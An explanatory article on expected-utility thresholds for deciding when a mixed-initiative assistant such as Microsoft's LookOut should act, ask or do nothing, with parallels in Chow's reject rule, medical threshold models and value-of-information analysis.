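# Act, ask or do nothing: expected-utility thresholds in mixed-initiative interfaces

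## What decision does a mixed-initiative assistant face?

In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the system may start the next step of a shared task. Most software waits for the user's command, but a mixed-initiative assistant also watches what the user is doing, guesses the user's goal and sometimes steps in without a request. Since the guess may be wrong, the assistant must choose each time whether to act on it, ask the user first or do nothing. In 1999 Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, described a way to make that choice with decision theory, the mathematical study of choosing when outcomes are uncertain. His test case was a calendar assistant called LookOut.

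### LookOut at work

LookOut ran on top of Outlook, Microsoft's mail and calendar program. *Systems and methods for directing automated services for messaging and scheduling* (Horvitz and Jacobs, 2003), a patent on the same method, gives the example of a message from Bob that reads "How about lunch on Thursday?" If the user wants that lunch in the calendar, the program helps most by entering "Lunch with Bob" at noon on Thursday before the user touches the mouse. But if the user is about to decline, or is only skimming the mail before a phone call, they have to close a calendar window they didn't want.

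LookOut worked in two stages, which Horvitz describes in his 1999 paper on the system, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. When the user opened a message, a text classifier trained on about a thousand messages estimated how likely it was that the user now wanted to see the calendar or schedule something. This estimate is the goal probability, the probability given the evidence that the user has the goal the service would meet. LookOut then used it to decide whether to act, ask or do nothing.

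The second stage ran only if the program had decided to act or the user had agreed. LookOut searched the subject line and body for a date and time. It interpreted relative dates from the day the message was written, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's message meant today, and it had stock interpretations for phrases such as "later in the week" or "grab lunch". It then opened an appointment form, filled in what it could, and left the user to correct and save the result. If the text did not yield a definite day and hour, LookOut displayed the most relevant day, week or month instead. This fallback dealt with uncertainty about the date, which could remain even when a message almost certainly called for the calendar.

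Users could choose how much the program did on its own. In manual mode it acted only on a click, although it could put a red check mark on its icon whenever it would otherwise have acted by itself. In automated mode it opened Outlook's windows, filled in the fields and displayed any questions in ordinary dialog boxes. In "social-agent" mode, an animated character spoke the questions and listened for the reply. If the user said "sure" or "do it", the program went ahead, but if the user said "not now" or "go away", the character nodded and disappeared.

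If a busy user did not reply, LookOut waited, had its character make an apologetic gesture, and then removed it from the screen. The wait depended on the goal probability and grew longer if the microphone picked up a "hmmm" or an "uh". Horvitz wanted LookOut to behave like a courteous butler who notices when the master is too busy to answer. If LookOut stayed quiet when the user wanted help, the user could start the service with one click on its icon.

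LookOut was a research prototype, though Microsoft showed it in a national television commercial in 1998, according to the company's web page for *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). It is a different program from Lookout, the Outlook search add-on whose purchase was reported in a Microsoft (2004) blog post.

### Agents or direct manipulation

When Horvitz wrote, researchers openly disputed whether software should step in at all. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated the question at two conferences in early 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) printed excerpts from the debates.

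Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, his 1982 term for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the effect within a tenth of a second and can reverse it. One of his examples plotted the ages of 4,700 young offenders against the days each had waited for a treatment decision. Odd lines in the plot, which his team suspected were a bug, turned out to be groups of youths whom the police had brought in on the same day, in the same county, on the same drug charge. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate such patterns, which people see at once. But his main concern was responsibility. He thought that people take responsibility for the result when they can see and predict what the machine does, and that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents eroded this sense of responsibility.

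Maes argued that computer users had become overloaded and that overloaded people delegate. A computer had once held only what its single, trained user put there, but untrained users now faced a Web that changed by the hour and more tasks than they could keep track of. She said she would not repair her own car even if it had a perfect interface for the purpose, and she did not mind giving up control over the details as long as the mechanic did a reasonable job. Her group's agents tracked a person's habits and offered suggestions, such as a nearby web page on a favourite subject.

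The two disagreed less than the billing suggests. Maes called the approaches complementary, since an agent still needs a good interface beneath it and the user must be able to bypass the agent. Shneiderman accepted adaptive algorithms that stay out of sight, like a car's engine controls, as long as the behaviour the user sees remains predictable.

An exchange between Maes and Shneiderman about cockpits and medical systems comes closest to the decision that LookOut faced. Maes said that she had kept to problems where errors do little harm, because an agent that is always right would be very hard to build. Shneiderman replied that operators tend to switch off an automatic system they cannot predict. Both answers depend on the harm a wrong action can do. But under Maes's approach the designer judges that harm only once, when choosing the application, while the harm from a mail assistant's errors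 can vary from one message to the next.

Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, had already described agents for mail and meetings that compared each new situation with remembered ones and computed a confidence score for what the user would do next. Above a "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggested the action. Above a higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and kept a record for the user to inspect. Users set both thresholds separately for each action, so they could require more confidence for actions that were hard to reverse. The choice between acting, suggesting and staying quiet is therefore at least six years older than the LookOut paper. But the 1993 design offered no basis for setting a threshold at one value rather than another. Its score measured how closely the nearest remembered cases matched the new situation and how far they agreed with each other,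 so a score of 0.8 did not necessarily mean being right 80% of the time. Horvitz instead used a probability and calculated the thresholds from what each outcome is worth to the user.

Horvitz also declined to take a side in the dispute. In a second piece from 1999, *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction*, he argued for combining automation and direct control. LookOut is an example: the program does the tedious part and puts the result in an ordinary Outlook form that the user can edit. This meets Shneiderman's demand for control fairly well but does less for predictability, because the program may act on one message and ask about the next for reasons hidden in a classifier. Shneiderman had also ended the debate by calling for tests of real users doing real tasks. Horvitz's paper reports a study of when users want help to arrive, but it doesn't compare people scheduling with and without LookOut.

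### Lumiere and the Office Assistant

*The Lumiere Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a predecessor of LookOut that inferred what help a software user needed from the person's background, actions and typed queries. The project, which also led to a much more famous system, began in 1993, and its main prototype worked with the Excel spreadsheet.

Horvitz and colleagues first tested how well human experts could do the assistant's job. The experts sat in a separate room, watched a user's screen and typed advice, while the user believed that the advice came from an experimental help system. The experts could often identify the user's goal but were usually unsure of it. Bad advice was harmful because users took it seriously and began experimenting with whatever feature the expert had mentioned. The expert then concluded that the guess had been right and sent more advice based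 on it. With practice, the experts gave advice more sparingly and began to phrase it conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then..."). An assistant that learns from its users' reactions can make the experts' early mistake if it treats a user's going along with a suggestion as confirmation that the suggestion was right.

The Excel prototype continually estimated the probability of each of about 40 problems the user might be having, and separately the probability that the user would welcome help at that moment. When the second probability passed a threshold, a small window opened with the most likely advice. If the user ignored it, the window displayed an apology and closed, and the program did not offer help again until its ranking of the likely topics changed. The window had a slider, which the researchers called a "volume control", for moving the threshold. The prototype therefore chose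 between two options, helping and not helping. The team had experimented with calculating when a question would be worth asking, but the prototype relied on evidence it observed and queries from the user. LookOut added asking the user as a third option.

In January 1997 Microsoft shipped the Office Assistant, the animated helper that became known as Clippy, as part of Office 97. The abstract of the 1998 paper calls Lumiere the basis for the Assistant, while Microsoft's web page for the paper calls it the basis for "components of" the Assistant. The body of the paper supports the narrower wording. The shipped product used Bayesian inference, which updates probabilities as evidence comes in, and covered far more user goals than the prototype, up to thousands in each application. But it kept no lasting profile of the user and did not reason about the user's competence. It considered only a few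 recent, simple actions, and when the user typed a question, it ignored what the user had just been doing. Horvitz and colleagues also state that Office left out the facility for offering help unprompted on the basis of likelihood or expected utility, so the inferred advice appeared only when a user asked for it.

Yet the Assistant did interrupt people. Horvitz explains in *Lumiere Project*, a page on his website, that the Office team used a fairly simple set of rules to bring the character forward with tips. When the researchers heard of the plan, they worried that it would distract users. The character also came partly from Microsoft Bob, a failed product built around a social interface. According to Technologizer's *Bob and Beyond* (2010), an insider's memoir, the Office group took over Bob's code, partly because of Horvitz's prototype.

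The press panned the Assistant almost without exception, as Microsoft's *More about learning from the past* concedes, though the company kept receiving letters from people who loved it. The researchers had an obvious interest in distancing themselves from such a product, but their 1998 list of what Office left out is specific and technical, and it appeared in a paper that otherwise claimed the Assistant as a descendant of their work. If the list is accurate, the Assistant's failure is little evidence about expected-utility rules, because no such rule decided when the character appeared. The failure also doesn't show that users would have liked the character better with one.

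### What the choice depends on

Horvitz's rule is to take the option with the highest expected utility. A utility is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good an outcome is for the user. An option's expected utility is the average of its utilities over the user's possible goals, weighted by the probability of each goal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that opening the calendar is worth 1 if the user wants it and 0 if not. Doing nothing is worth 0.4 if the user wants the calendar, since they can open it by hand, and 0.9 if not. At a goal probability of 0.5, acting averages 0.5 and doing nothing averages 0.65, so a program with only those two options should do nothing. Now suppose the program can also ask, that a question lowers the value by 0.1 whatever the answer, and that the program then does the right thing. Asking is worth 0.9 if the user wants the calendar and 0.8 if not, which averages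 0.85 and beats both alternatives. At a goal probability of 0.95 acting is better than asking, and at 0.05 doing nothing is. The program can therefore choose by comparing one probability with two thresholds. The patent by Horvitz and Jacobs uses 0.4 and 0.7 as sample thresholds, so a message rated 0.6 leads to a question.

Five of the twelve design principles in Horvitz's paper concern this calculation. Two of them give its basic form, in which the system should treat the user's goal as uncertain and weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting under that uncertainty. The principle about dialog adds the option of asking the user, and the system should take into account that a needless question is a nuisance.

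The other two principles change the numbers in the calculation. One is to make poor guesses less disruptive, through windows that time out and easy ways to dismiss the assistant. If an unwanted calendar were so easy to dismiss that the outcome was worth 0.6 instead of 0, acting at even odds would average 0.8. Acting would then beat doing nothing and come close to asking, even though the program's guesses had not improved. The other principle, doing less but doing it correctly, adds milder actions to the options. A week view is less useful than a finished appointment when the program's guess at the day is right, but much less of a nuisance when the guess is wrong. Good interface design can partly substitute for good inference, which was roughly Shneiderman's point.

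The decision described so far is made once, with no plan for what to do if it does not work out. That was enough for LookOut, because when a user ignored its question, the character left the screen, the icon stayed where it was, and the user lost a few clicks at most. An assistant that has to settle whether a meeting should go ahead is in a harder position, as the designers of Electric Elves, a set of office agents, found. If it asks someone who is away from the desk, the other participants are left waiting, so it may need to work out beforehand how long to wait, whom to ask next and when to decide by itself. Such a plan requires more knowledge than LookOut's rule does, including how quickly people respond and how much harm each minute of delay does. When does an assistant need to plan ahead in this way?

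## How do the two thresholds follow from expected utility?

A multi-step plan has to improve on LookOut's single decision, so this section first states that decision exactly. The calculation uses six utilities and basic algebra. Choosing between acting and doing nothing requires four of the utilities, and the other two are needed when the program can also ask.

### Acting or doing nothing

The user either has the goal or does not, and the program either acts or does not, which makes four outcomes. Horvitz writes A for acting, G for the goal and ¬ for "not", so u(A,¬G) is the utility of acting when the user does not have the goal. With the invented calendar numbers, the four utilities are:

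| | User has the goal (G) | User does not have it (¬G) |
|---|---|---|
| Program acts (A) | u(A,G) = 1 | u(A,¬G) = 0 |
| Program does nothing (¬A) | u(¬A,G) = 0.4 | u(¬A,¬G) = 0.9 |

The program doesn't know which column it is in, so it averages across each row. If p stands for the goal probability p(G|E), where E is the evidence, the two expected utilities are:

eu(A|E) = p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

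eu(¬A|E) = p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

In the example, acting is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which is simply p. Doing nothing is worth 0.4p + 0.9(1 − p), or 0.9 − 0.5p. The two are equal when 1.5p = 0.9, so when p = 0.6. This is the action threshold, p*. If the program cannot ask, it should act above 0.6 and do nothing below. Horvitz describes this step, setting the two expected utilities equal and solving for the probability, but does not print the result. For any four utilities it is:

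p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)])

The formula for p* depends on two differences in utility. The first, u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G), is the harm of acting on a wrong guess compared with leaving the user alone, which here is 0.9. The second, u(A,G) − u(¬A,G), is the benefit of acting on a right guess compared with letting the user do the work, which here is 0.6. So p* is the harm divided by the sum of harm and benefit, or 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6. If the program acts on 100 messages that each have a goal probability of 0.6, the user gains 0.6 about 60 times and loses 0.9 about 40 times, so the gains and losses each total about 36 and cancel out.

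The threshold p* depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit, so it stays at 0.6 if a designer multiplies all four utilities by ten or adds the same amount to both entries in one column. Acting whenever the user probably has the goal is the right rule only if harm and benefit are equal. In the example, the harm is one and a half times the benefit, so the odds that the user has the goal must be better than three to two for the system to act.

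The formula applies only if both differences are positive. If the program fills in appointments so badly that the user would have done as well by hand, u(A,G) is no higher than u(¬A,G). Acting then has no benefit even when the guess is right, so no goal probability is high enough to justify it. Horvitz makes much the same point in his first design principle, that automation should offer genuine value over what users can get through direct manipulation.

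Horvitz graphs the comparison as two crossing lines, with the goal probability on the horizontal axis and expected utility on the vertical axis. In the example, as the probability goes from 0 (the user certainly does not want the calendar) to 1 (the user certainly does), the line for acting rises from 0 to 1 and the line for doing nothing falls from 0.9 to 0.4. The lines cross at a probability of 0.6, so the program should act above that probability and do nothing below it. The expected utility of the better option is lowest at the crossing, where both options give 0.6.

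### Asking as a third line

Horvitz labels asking D, for dialog. It adds two utilities, u(D,G) = 0.9 and u(D,¬G) = 0.8, from which the asking cost of 0.1 has already been taken off. The expected utility of asking has the same form as before:

eu(D|E) = p × u(D,G) + (1 − p) × u(D,¬G)

That is 0.8 + 0.1p, an almost flat line. At the left edge of the graph it lies just below the line for doing nothing, and at the right edge just below the line for acting. In between it passes well above the bottom of the V. It therefore crosses the V twice, and those crossings are the two thresholds. Setting asking equal to doing nothing gives the lower threshold, and setting asking equal to acting gives the upper one:

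lower threshold = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(D,¬G)] / ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(D,¬G)] + [u(D,G) − u(¬A,G)]) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.167

upper threshold = [u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(D,G)]) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.889

Below 0.167 the program should do nothing, between 0.167 and 0.889 it should ask, and above 0.889 it should act. Three probabilities, one from each range, show the comparison:

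| Goal probability | Acting | Doing nothing | Asking | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.81 | Do nothing |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.85 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.425 | 0.895 | Act |

The thresholds have a shorter form when a question lowers utility by the same amount whatever the answer, and the program always does the right thing afterwards. Compared with doing nothing, asking always loses 0.1 and gains the benefit of 0.6 only if the user has the goal. Asking is better than doing nothing when p × 0.6 exceeds 0.1, so the lower threshold is the loss from asking divided by the benefit. Compared with acting, asking again loses 0.1, and it prevents the harm of 0.9 only if the user doesn't have the goal. Asking is better than acting when (1 − p) × 0.9 exceeds 0.1, so the upper threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the loss from asking to the harm.

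The range in which the program asks covers nearly three quarters of the scale here, but the share of messages it asks about depends on the classifier's ratings. With these thresholds, it would ask few questions if most ratings were close to 0 or 1, and many if most were around 0.5.

Raising the asking cost narrows the range where asking is best from both ends. At a cost of 0.2 the thresholds are 0.333 and 0.778. At 0.36 they meet at 0.6, which is p*, because the asking line now only touches the bottom of the V. If the cost rises further, asking is never the best option, and the program chooses between acting and doing nothing with p* as its only threshold. A designer therefore needs to compare the three options only at p* to find out whether asking is ever worthwhile.

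Horvitz's account is a little loose on this point. He says that asking is typically better than acting when the user does not have the goal and typically worse when the user does, and that two thresholds can guide the program in such circumstances. But suppose the asking cost is 0.4, so that u(D,G) is 0.6 and u(D,¬G) is 0.5. Both of his conditions hold, since 0.5 is more than 0 and 0.6 is less than 1. Yet at a goal probability of 0.6, asking is worth 0.56, while acting and doing nothing are each worth 0.6, and asking is not the best option at any other probability either. The formulas then give a "lower" threshold of 0.667 and an "upper" one of 0.556. LookOut computed its thresholds from utilities that users could enter themselves, so a user who strongly disliked questions could have produced this case. Such a program should check whether the thresholds are reversed and, if they are, ignore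 both and use p*.

### How context moves the thresholds

The thresholds change with the utilities, so the best response to the same message can differ by time of day. Horvitz gives three examples of circumstances that can change the utilities: a user in a hurry, a user absorbed in another task, and a screen with free space.

Having to open the calendar by hand is worse for a user in a hurry. If this lowers u(¬A,G) from 0.4 to 0.1, the benefit of acting on a right guess rises from 0.6 to 0.9. That equals the harm of acting on a wrong guess, so p* drops to 0.5. The lower threshold drops to 0.111, but the upper threshold stays at 0.889 because it comes from comparing acting with asking, which does not involve the value of doing nothing. The program therefore asks about some messages it would otherwise have left alone, such as one rated 0.14, but still acts without asking only above 0.889.

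This last result may look odd because the calculation doesn't yet account for how little patience people in a hurry tend to have for questions. If the hurry also doubles the asking cost to 0.2, the thresholds become 0.222 and 0.778. The system then leaves the message rated 0.14 alone again, and for a message rated 0.8, which would normally lead to a question, it opens an appointment form without asking. A designer who models a hurried user by changing only one number can therefore move the lower threshold in the wrong direction.

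Spare screen space affects a different utility, u(A,¬G), which is higher on a large screen because an unwanted calendar covers less of what the user was looking at. If it rises from 0 to 0.6, the value used earlier for a calendar that is easy to dismiss, the harm of a wrong guess falls from 0.9 to 0.3. Then p* falls to 0.333 and the upper threshold to 0.667, while the lower threshold does not change.

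| Situation | Changed utilities | p* | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | none | 0.6 | 0.167 | 0.889 |
| User in a hurry | u(¬A,G) = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.889 |
| User in a hurry who also minds questions more | u(¬A,G) = 0.1, u(D,G) = 0.8, u(D,¬G) = 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.222 | 0.778 |
| Unwanted calendar does little harm | u(A,¬G) = 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.667 |

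Deep concentration has the opposite effect to a large screen. If a calendar opens unasked while someone is absorbed in writing a report, they lose a few clicks and also have to find their way back to the sentence they were writing. A right guess helps about as much as before, but a wrong guess does more harm. The program then needs more right guesses to make up for each wrong one, so it should act only at a higher goal probability. A spoken question would also break the user's concentration, and if this lowers the utility of asking, the lower threshold rises too. The program will then probably do nothing most of the time until the user stops concentrating.

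LookOut's users could also set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that a hand-picked threshold still implies a set of utilities, and a designer can use the short formulas to recover part of them. The sample thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7 in the patent by Horvitz and Jacobs imply that the disutility of a question is 40% of the benefit of a right action and 30% of the harm of a wrong one, provided that answers are reliable and the disutility is the same whether or not the user wants the action. In the calendar example, the corresponding shares are 17% and 11%, so someone who chose the patent's thresholds for that calendar would have to find questions more than twice as annoying as in the example. The patent's figures are probably round numbers for illustration, but the same calculation works with a real user's settings.

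### The same rule in pattern recognition and medicine

Researchers in at least two other fields had arrived at thresholds of this form before LookOut. Horvitz's 1999 paper cites neither of their rules, and he could have reached the same form without borrowing from them. When anyone compares three options by expected utility, with two possible states of the world and fixed utilities, each option's expected utility is a straight line in the probability of one state, and the three lines give at most two thresholds.

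C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation worked on machines that read printed characters, such as numerals in magnetic ink on cheques. Poor printing and electrical noise could make a 4 look like a 9, so his machine could either name a character or reject it as unreadable. In a 1957 paper (reprinted in Agrawala 1977, *Machine Recognition of Patterns*), Chow assigned a loss to each result, highest for a misreading, lower for a rejection and lowest for a correct reading. He took the aim of minimising expected loss from statistical decision theory, citing Abraham Wald's book on the subject. When every misreading has the same loss, the machine should accept the most probable character only if its probability is at least (loss from error − loss from rejection) / (loss from error − loss from a correct reading). If an error has a loss of 1, a rejection 0.2 and a correct reading 0, the threshold is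 0.8.

Chow returned to the rule in 1970, and it is now usually called Chow's rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it for two classes, with a loss of 1 for any error and c for a rejection. The classifier should choose the positive class if its probability is above 1 − c, the negative class if it is below c, and neither in between. This is LookOut's rule with the harm of a wrong action and the benefit of a right one both set to 1, since the asking cost divided by the benefit is then c and the upper threshold is 1 − c. Rejection stops being worthwhile when c reaches 0.5, just as asking did at 0.36 in the calendar example. Machine-learning researchers still treat the rule as the definition of optimal rejection. For example, *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) uses a version of it as the standard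 a new method has to match.

The 2020 paper also points out that the rule doesn't require an exact probability. With c at 0.2, it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8. Likewise, LookOut's classifier can be quite wrong about a message as long as it puts the message on the correct side of each threshold. Small errors near a threshold can change the decision, but the loss is small because the options on either side have almost the same expected utility there. If the true goal probability is 0.85 and the program estimates 0.9, it acts when it should have asked, and the user loses 0.035 in expected utility. If the true probability is 0.3, the same estimate leads to a loss of 0.53.

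Chow had a second way of setting the threshold, for designers who cannot say how bad an error or a rejection is. They decide what share of characters the machine may reject, then find the rule that makes the fewest errors within that limit. The rule is again a single threshold on the probability of the best guess, set just high enough that the machine rejects the permitted share. An assistant could similarly be limited to, say, one question for every twenty messages, but if the rule treated all errors alike, it would ignore the difference between showing an unwanted calendar and failing to show a wanted one.

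When Chow's machine rejects a character, its calculation ends there, so the loss assigned to rejection has to account for whatever someone does with the cheque afterwards. LookOut's middle option is to ask the user, and it then uses the answer to decide what to do. Medicine is closer to LookOut in this respect, because a doctor who is unsure can order a test and treat the patient according to the result.

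In 1975, Pauker and Kassirer proposed a single "therapeutic threshold" for cases in which no further test is available, as *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* recounts. This threshold is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) added the option of testing and derived two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold, test first between the two thresholds, and treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold.

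*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the single threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. If B is 0.6 and H is 0.9, the threshold is 0.6, the same as p* in the calendar example. Context also moves both thresholds in the same way. According to the paper on tuberculous meningitis, withholding treatment harms a severely ill patient more than a mildly ill one, so the threshold depends on the patient's condition. The severely ill patient corresponds to the user in a hurry, for whom doing nothing has become worse.

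Doctors have had the model for decades, but Djulbegovic and colleagues say that clinicians rarely use it because its thresholds look implausibly far from those at which doctors actually treat. One explanation they give is that people often don't choose by expected utility. Another is that researchers have applied the model to cases that break its assumption that utilities stay the same whatever the probability is.

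Djulbegovic and colleagues give the example of a patient who has already had one blood clot and may have another. If "disease" means a second clot and treatment is meant to prevent a second clot, the calculation counts the same event twice, once as a probability and once as a loss. They avoid this by treating the underlying condition as certain and putting the threshold on the risk of a new clot. The threshold then equals the harm of the drug divided by the share of clots it prevents. With invented figures, if the drug causes a serious bleed in 2% of patients, prevents 80% of clots, and the patient thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot, treatment is worthwhile once the risk of a clot exceeds 2.5%. For a patient who thinks a bleed is twice as bad as a clot, the threshold is 5%.

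The same assumption can fail in a calendar assistant, though for a different reason. Messages that clearly call for an appointment probably also tend to state a clear date, which makes the finished appointment more useful. Vaguer messages might have a goal probability around 0.6 and let the program do no better than show the right week. If that view is worth 0.7 to a user who wants the calendar, and the other utilities are unchanged, the benefit of acting is 0.3 instead of 0.6 and p* for those messages is 0.75. A program that applied the general threshold of 0.6 to all its mail would therefore act too readily on the vaguer messages. It can avoid this by letting the utilities depend on how precise a date it has found.

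Medical tests also make mistakes, and the medical version of the rule has terms for them. As *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* sets out, the expected utility of testing has four parts instead of two, because the result can be right or wrong for a sick patient and right or wrong for a healthy one. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives the resulting thresholds. If s is the share of sick patients whom the test correctly identifies, h the share of healthy patients whom it correctly clears, and L the combined cost and harm of the test itself, they are:

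testing threshold = [(1 − h) × H + L] / [(1 − h) × H + s × B]

test-treatment threshold = [h × H − L] / [h × H + (1 − s) × B]

With a perfect test, s and h are 1 and the formulas reduce to L/B and 1 − L/H. At the calendar's values (B = 0.6, H = 0.9, L = 0.1), these are again 0.167 and 0.889. If the test is right 90% of the time for sick and healthy patients alike, the thresholds move to 0.302 and 0.816, so the range in which testing is the best option narrows by nearly a third. Horvitz's rule has no separate terms for wrong answers, so a designer who expects users to misunderstand a question or reply carelessly has to lower u(D,G) and u(D,¬G).

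## What is a clarifying question worth?

LookOut's rule assigns two fixed utilities to asking, which Horvitz does not break down into parts. A question is useful only if the user replies and the program then does something better than it would have done without the reply. The two utilities therefore depend on unstated assumptions about how often users answer, how often the answers are right and what the program does next. A designer who states these assumptions can calculate how the thresholds should change when one of them fails.

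### A question as a two-step choice

In the simplest case, the user always answers truthfully and the program acts only after a yes. In the calendar example, the outcome is then worth 1 after a yes and 0.9 after a no. Subtracting k, the 0.1 of utility lost by asking, gives the fixed utilities of 0.9 and 0.8.

The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after the answer instead of before it, ignoring the asking cost. At a goal probability of 0.5, choosing after the answer is worth 0.95. Without an answer, the program's best choice is to do nothing, which is worth 0.65. The value of information is therefore 0.3.

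Only an answer that changes the program's choice adds to this value. Below the action threshold p*, the program would do nothing if it could not ask, so a no makes no difference, while a yes brings the benefit of acting on a right guess. Above p*, the program would act anyway, so only a no makes a difference, by preventing the harm of a wrong guess. This gives:

value of information below p* = p × [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)] = 0.6p

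value of information above p* = (1 − p) × [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] = 0.9(1 − p)

The program should ask when the value of information is greater than k. Setting each line equal to k recovers the threshold formulas, k/benefit (0.167) and 1 − k/harm (0.889).

The value of information is zero when the program is certain of the user's goal, at a probability of 0 or 1, and rises to a peak of 0.36 at p* = 0.6. If asking a question lowers utility by more than 0.36, the question is never worth asking. The peak is at 0.6, rather than at 0.5 where the goal is most uncertain, because an answer helps most when acting and doing nothing have equal expected utility.

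Statisticians developed this measure to decide whether more data would be worth the expense. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, first published in 1961, Raiffa and Schlaifer (2000) wanted to make the theory of utility and subjective probability usable in such decisions about sampling. In 1966 Ronald Howard explained the idea with a clairvoyant who could tell a company its rivals' lowest bid before it made its own. Van Dorp and Mazzuchi (2006) also use a clairvoyant in their lecture notes, *Value of Information*. If an investor expects to make $580 without help and $1,000 with a clairvoyant's help, the clairvoyant's advice is worth at most $420. For a calendar assistant, a truthful user takes the place of the clairvoyant, and the nuisance of being asked takes the place of the fee.

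### When nobody answers

LookOut asked questions of people who were reading their mail and were sometimes too busy to reply. Suppose the user replies with probability r, whatever their goal, and that if no reply comes after a short, harmless wait, the program immediately takes the option it would have chosen without asking. The question then disturbs the user every time but provides the value of information only with probability r, so the program should ask only when r times the value of information is greater than k.

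If users answer only a fraction r of questions, the thresholds move as if the asking cost had risen from k to k/r. When half of all questions go unanswered, an asking cost of 0.1 has the same effect as a cost of 0.2 with every question answered, and the thresholds move from 0.167 and 0.889 to 0.333 and 0.778. The value of information never exceeds 0.36, so a program with an asking cost of 0.1 should never ask if r is below 0.1 / 0.36, or about 0.28.

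When LookOut's question got no reply, its character apologised and left, so the program did nothing even when acting had the higher expected utility. With a reply rate of one half and a goal probability of 0.7, asking is worth 0.735 if the program acts after a silence but only 0.66 if it withdraws. Acting without asking is worth 0.7. A program that always withdraws after a silence should therefore ask less often above p* and act without asking on more messages. Its upper threshold is 0.667 instead of 0.778.

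The calculation changes if silence is evidence of what the user wants. LookOut treated closing the message without replying as a refusal, and its character nodded and disappeared. Suppose 80% of users who want the calendar reply to the question, compared with 40% of those who don't want it. At a goal probability of 0.7, a silence then lowers the probability to 0.44, which is below p*, so the program should withdraw. Asking is worth 0.786 if the program withdraws after a silence and 0.708 if it opens the calendar, so LookOut's default of withdrawing is right in this case. Which default is better depends on why people don't answer, and a designer would have to find that out by observing users.

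### When the answer is wrong

Spoken replies can also be unreliable. LookOut accepted "yeah" and "nah", which a speech recogniser could confuse, and a user may say "sure" without having listened. After discussing the clairvoyant, Van Dorp and Mazzuchi likewise consider an ordinary expert, whose forecast can be wrong.

If a is the share of correct answers from each kind of user, the peak value of information in the example falls from 0.36 to 0.36 × (2a − 1). At 90% accuracy it is 0.288. If 10% of users said nothing and the rest answered correctly, it would be 0.324. Wrong answers do more harm than silence because they lead the program to the worse choice, while silence leaves it with its best default. If asking reduces utility by 0.1, the program should never ask when fewer than about 64% of answers are right. The effects of silence and wrong answers multiply, so if half of the users reply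 and 10% of the replies are wrong, a question is worth at most 0.144 before subtracting the 0.1, which barely justifies asking.

Unreliable answers can make a question useless even if asking it has no downside. Suppose the goal probability is 0.1 and the user says yes. If answers are 90% accurate, the probability rises only to 0.5. Out of 100 such messages, the program would receive a yes from nine of the 10 users who want the calendar and from nine of the 90 who don't. Because 0.5 is still below p*, the program should do nothing, just as it should after a no. Either answer changes the probability but not what the program does, so the question has no value.

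### Information gain and decision value

Information gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty from an answer, usually measured in bits. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. A choice between four equally likely possibilities has an entropy of 2 bits. A completely reliable answer removes all the uncertainty, so its information gain equals the entropy before the question was asked.

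Unlike the value of information, this measure contains no utilities. Five questions from the calendar example show how far the two can differ:

| Question | Information gain | Value of information | Worth asking at a cost of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user want the calendar? (p = 0.8) | 0.72 bits | 0.18 | Yes |
| Same question, p = 0.2 | 0.72 bits | 0.12 | Yes |
| Same question, p = 0.8, but an unwanted calendar is easy to dismiss (u(A,¬G) = 0.6) | 0.72 bits | 0.06 | No, act |
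| Same question, p = 0.1, and 10% of answers are wrong | 0.21 bits | 0 | No, do nothing |
| Which of four restaurants is the lunch at? | 2 bits | 0 | No |

The restaurant question removes the most uncertainty, so a program that ranked questions by information gain would ask it first. But if the program would open the same appointment form for all four restaurants, the answer wouldn't change what it does. The first three questions have the same information gain, yet the program should ask in two of those cases and act without asking in the other.

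Information gain still has a practical advantage because nobody has to put a number on the harm of an error. It can work well when all mistakes are about equally bad and the uncertainty concerns only things that affect the action. Recent work on language models uses both measures.

### Which measure do language-model agents use?

Large language models tend to answer an unclear request instead of asking what it means. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward" when the table lists one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. A prompted model asked for "more context", learned nothing new from the reply and gave 131,028, which combined the wrong figures. After training, a model asked which period the user meant and gave the correct figure, 73,260.

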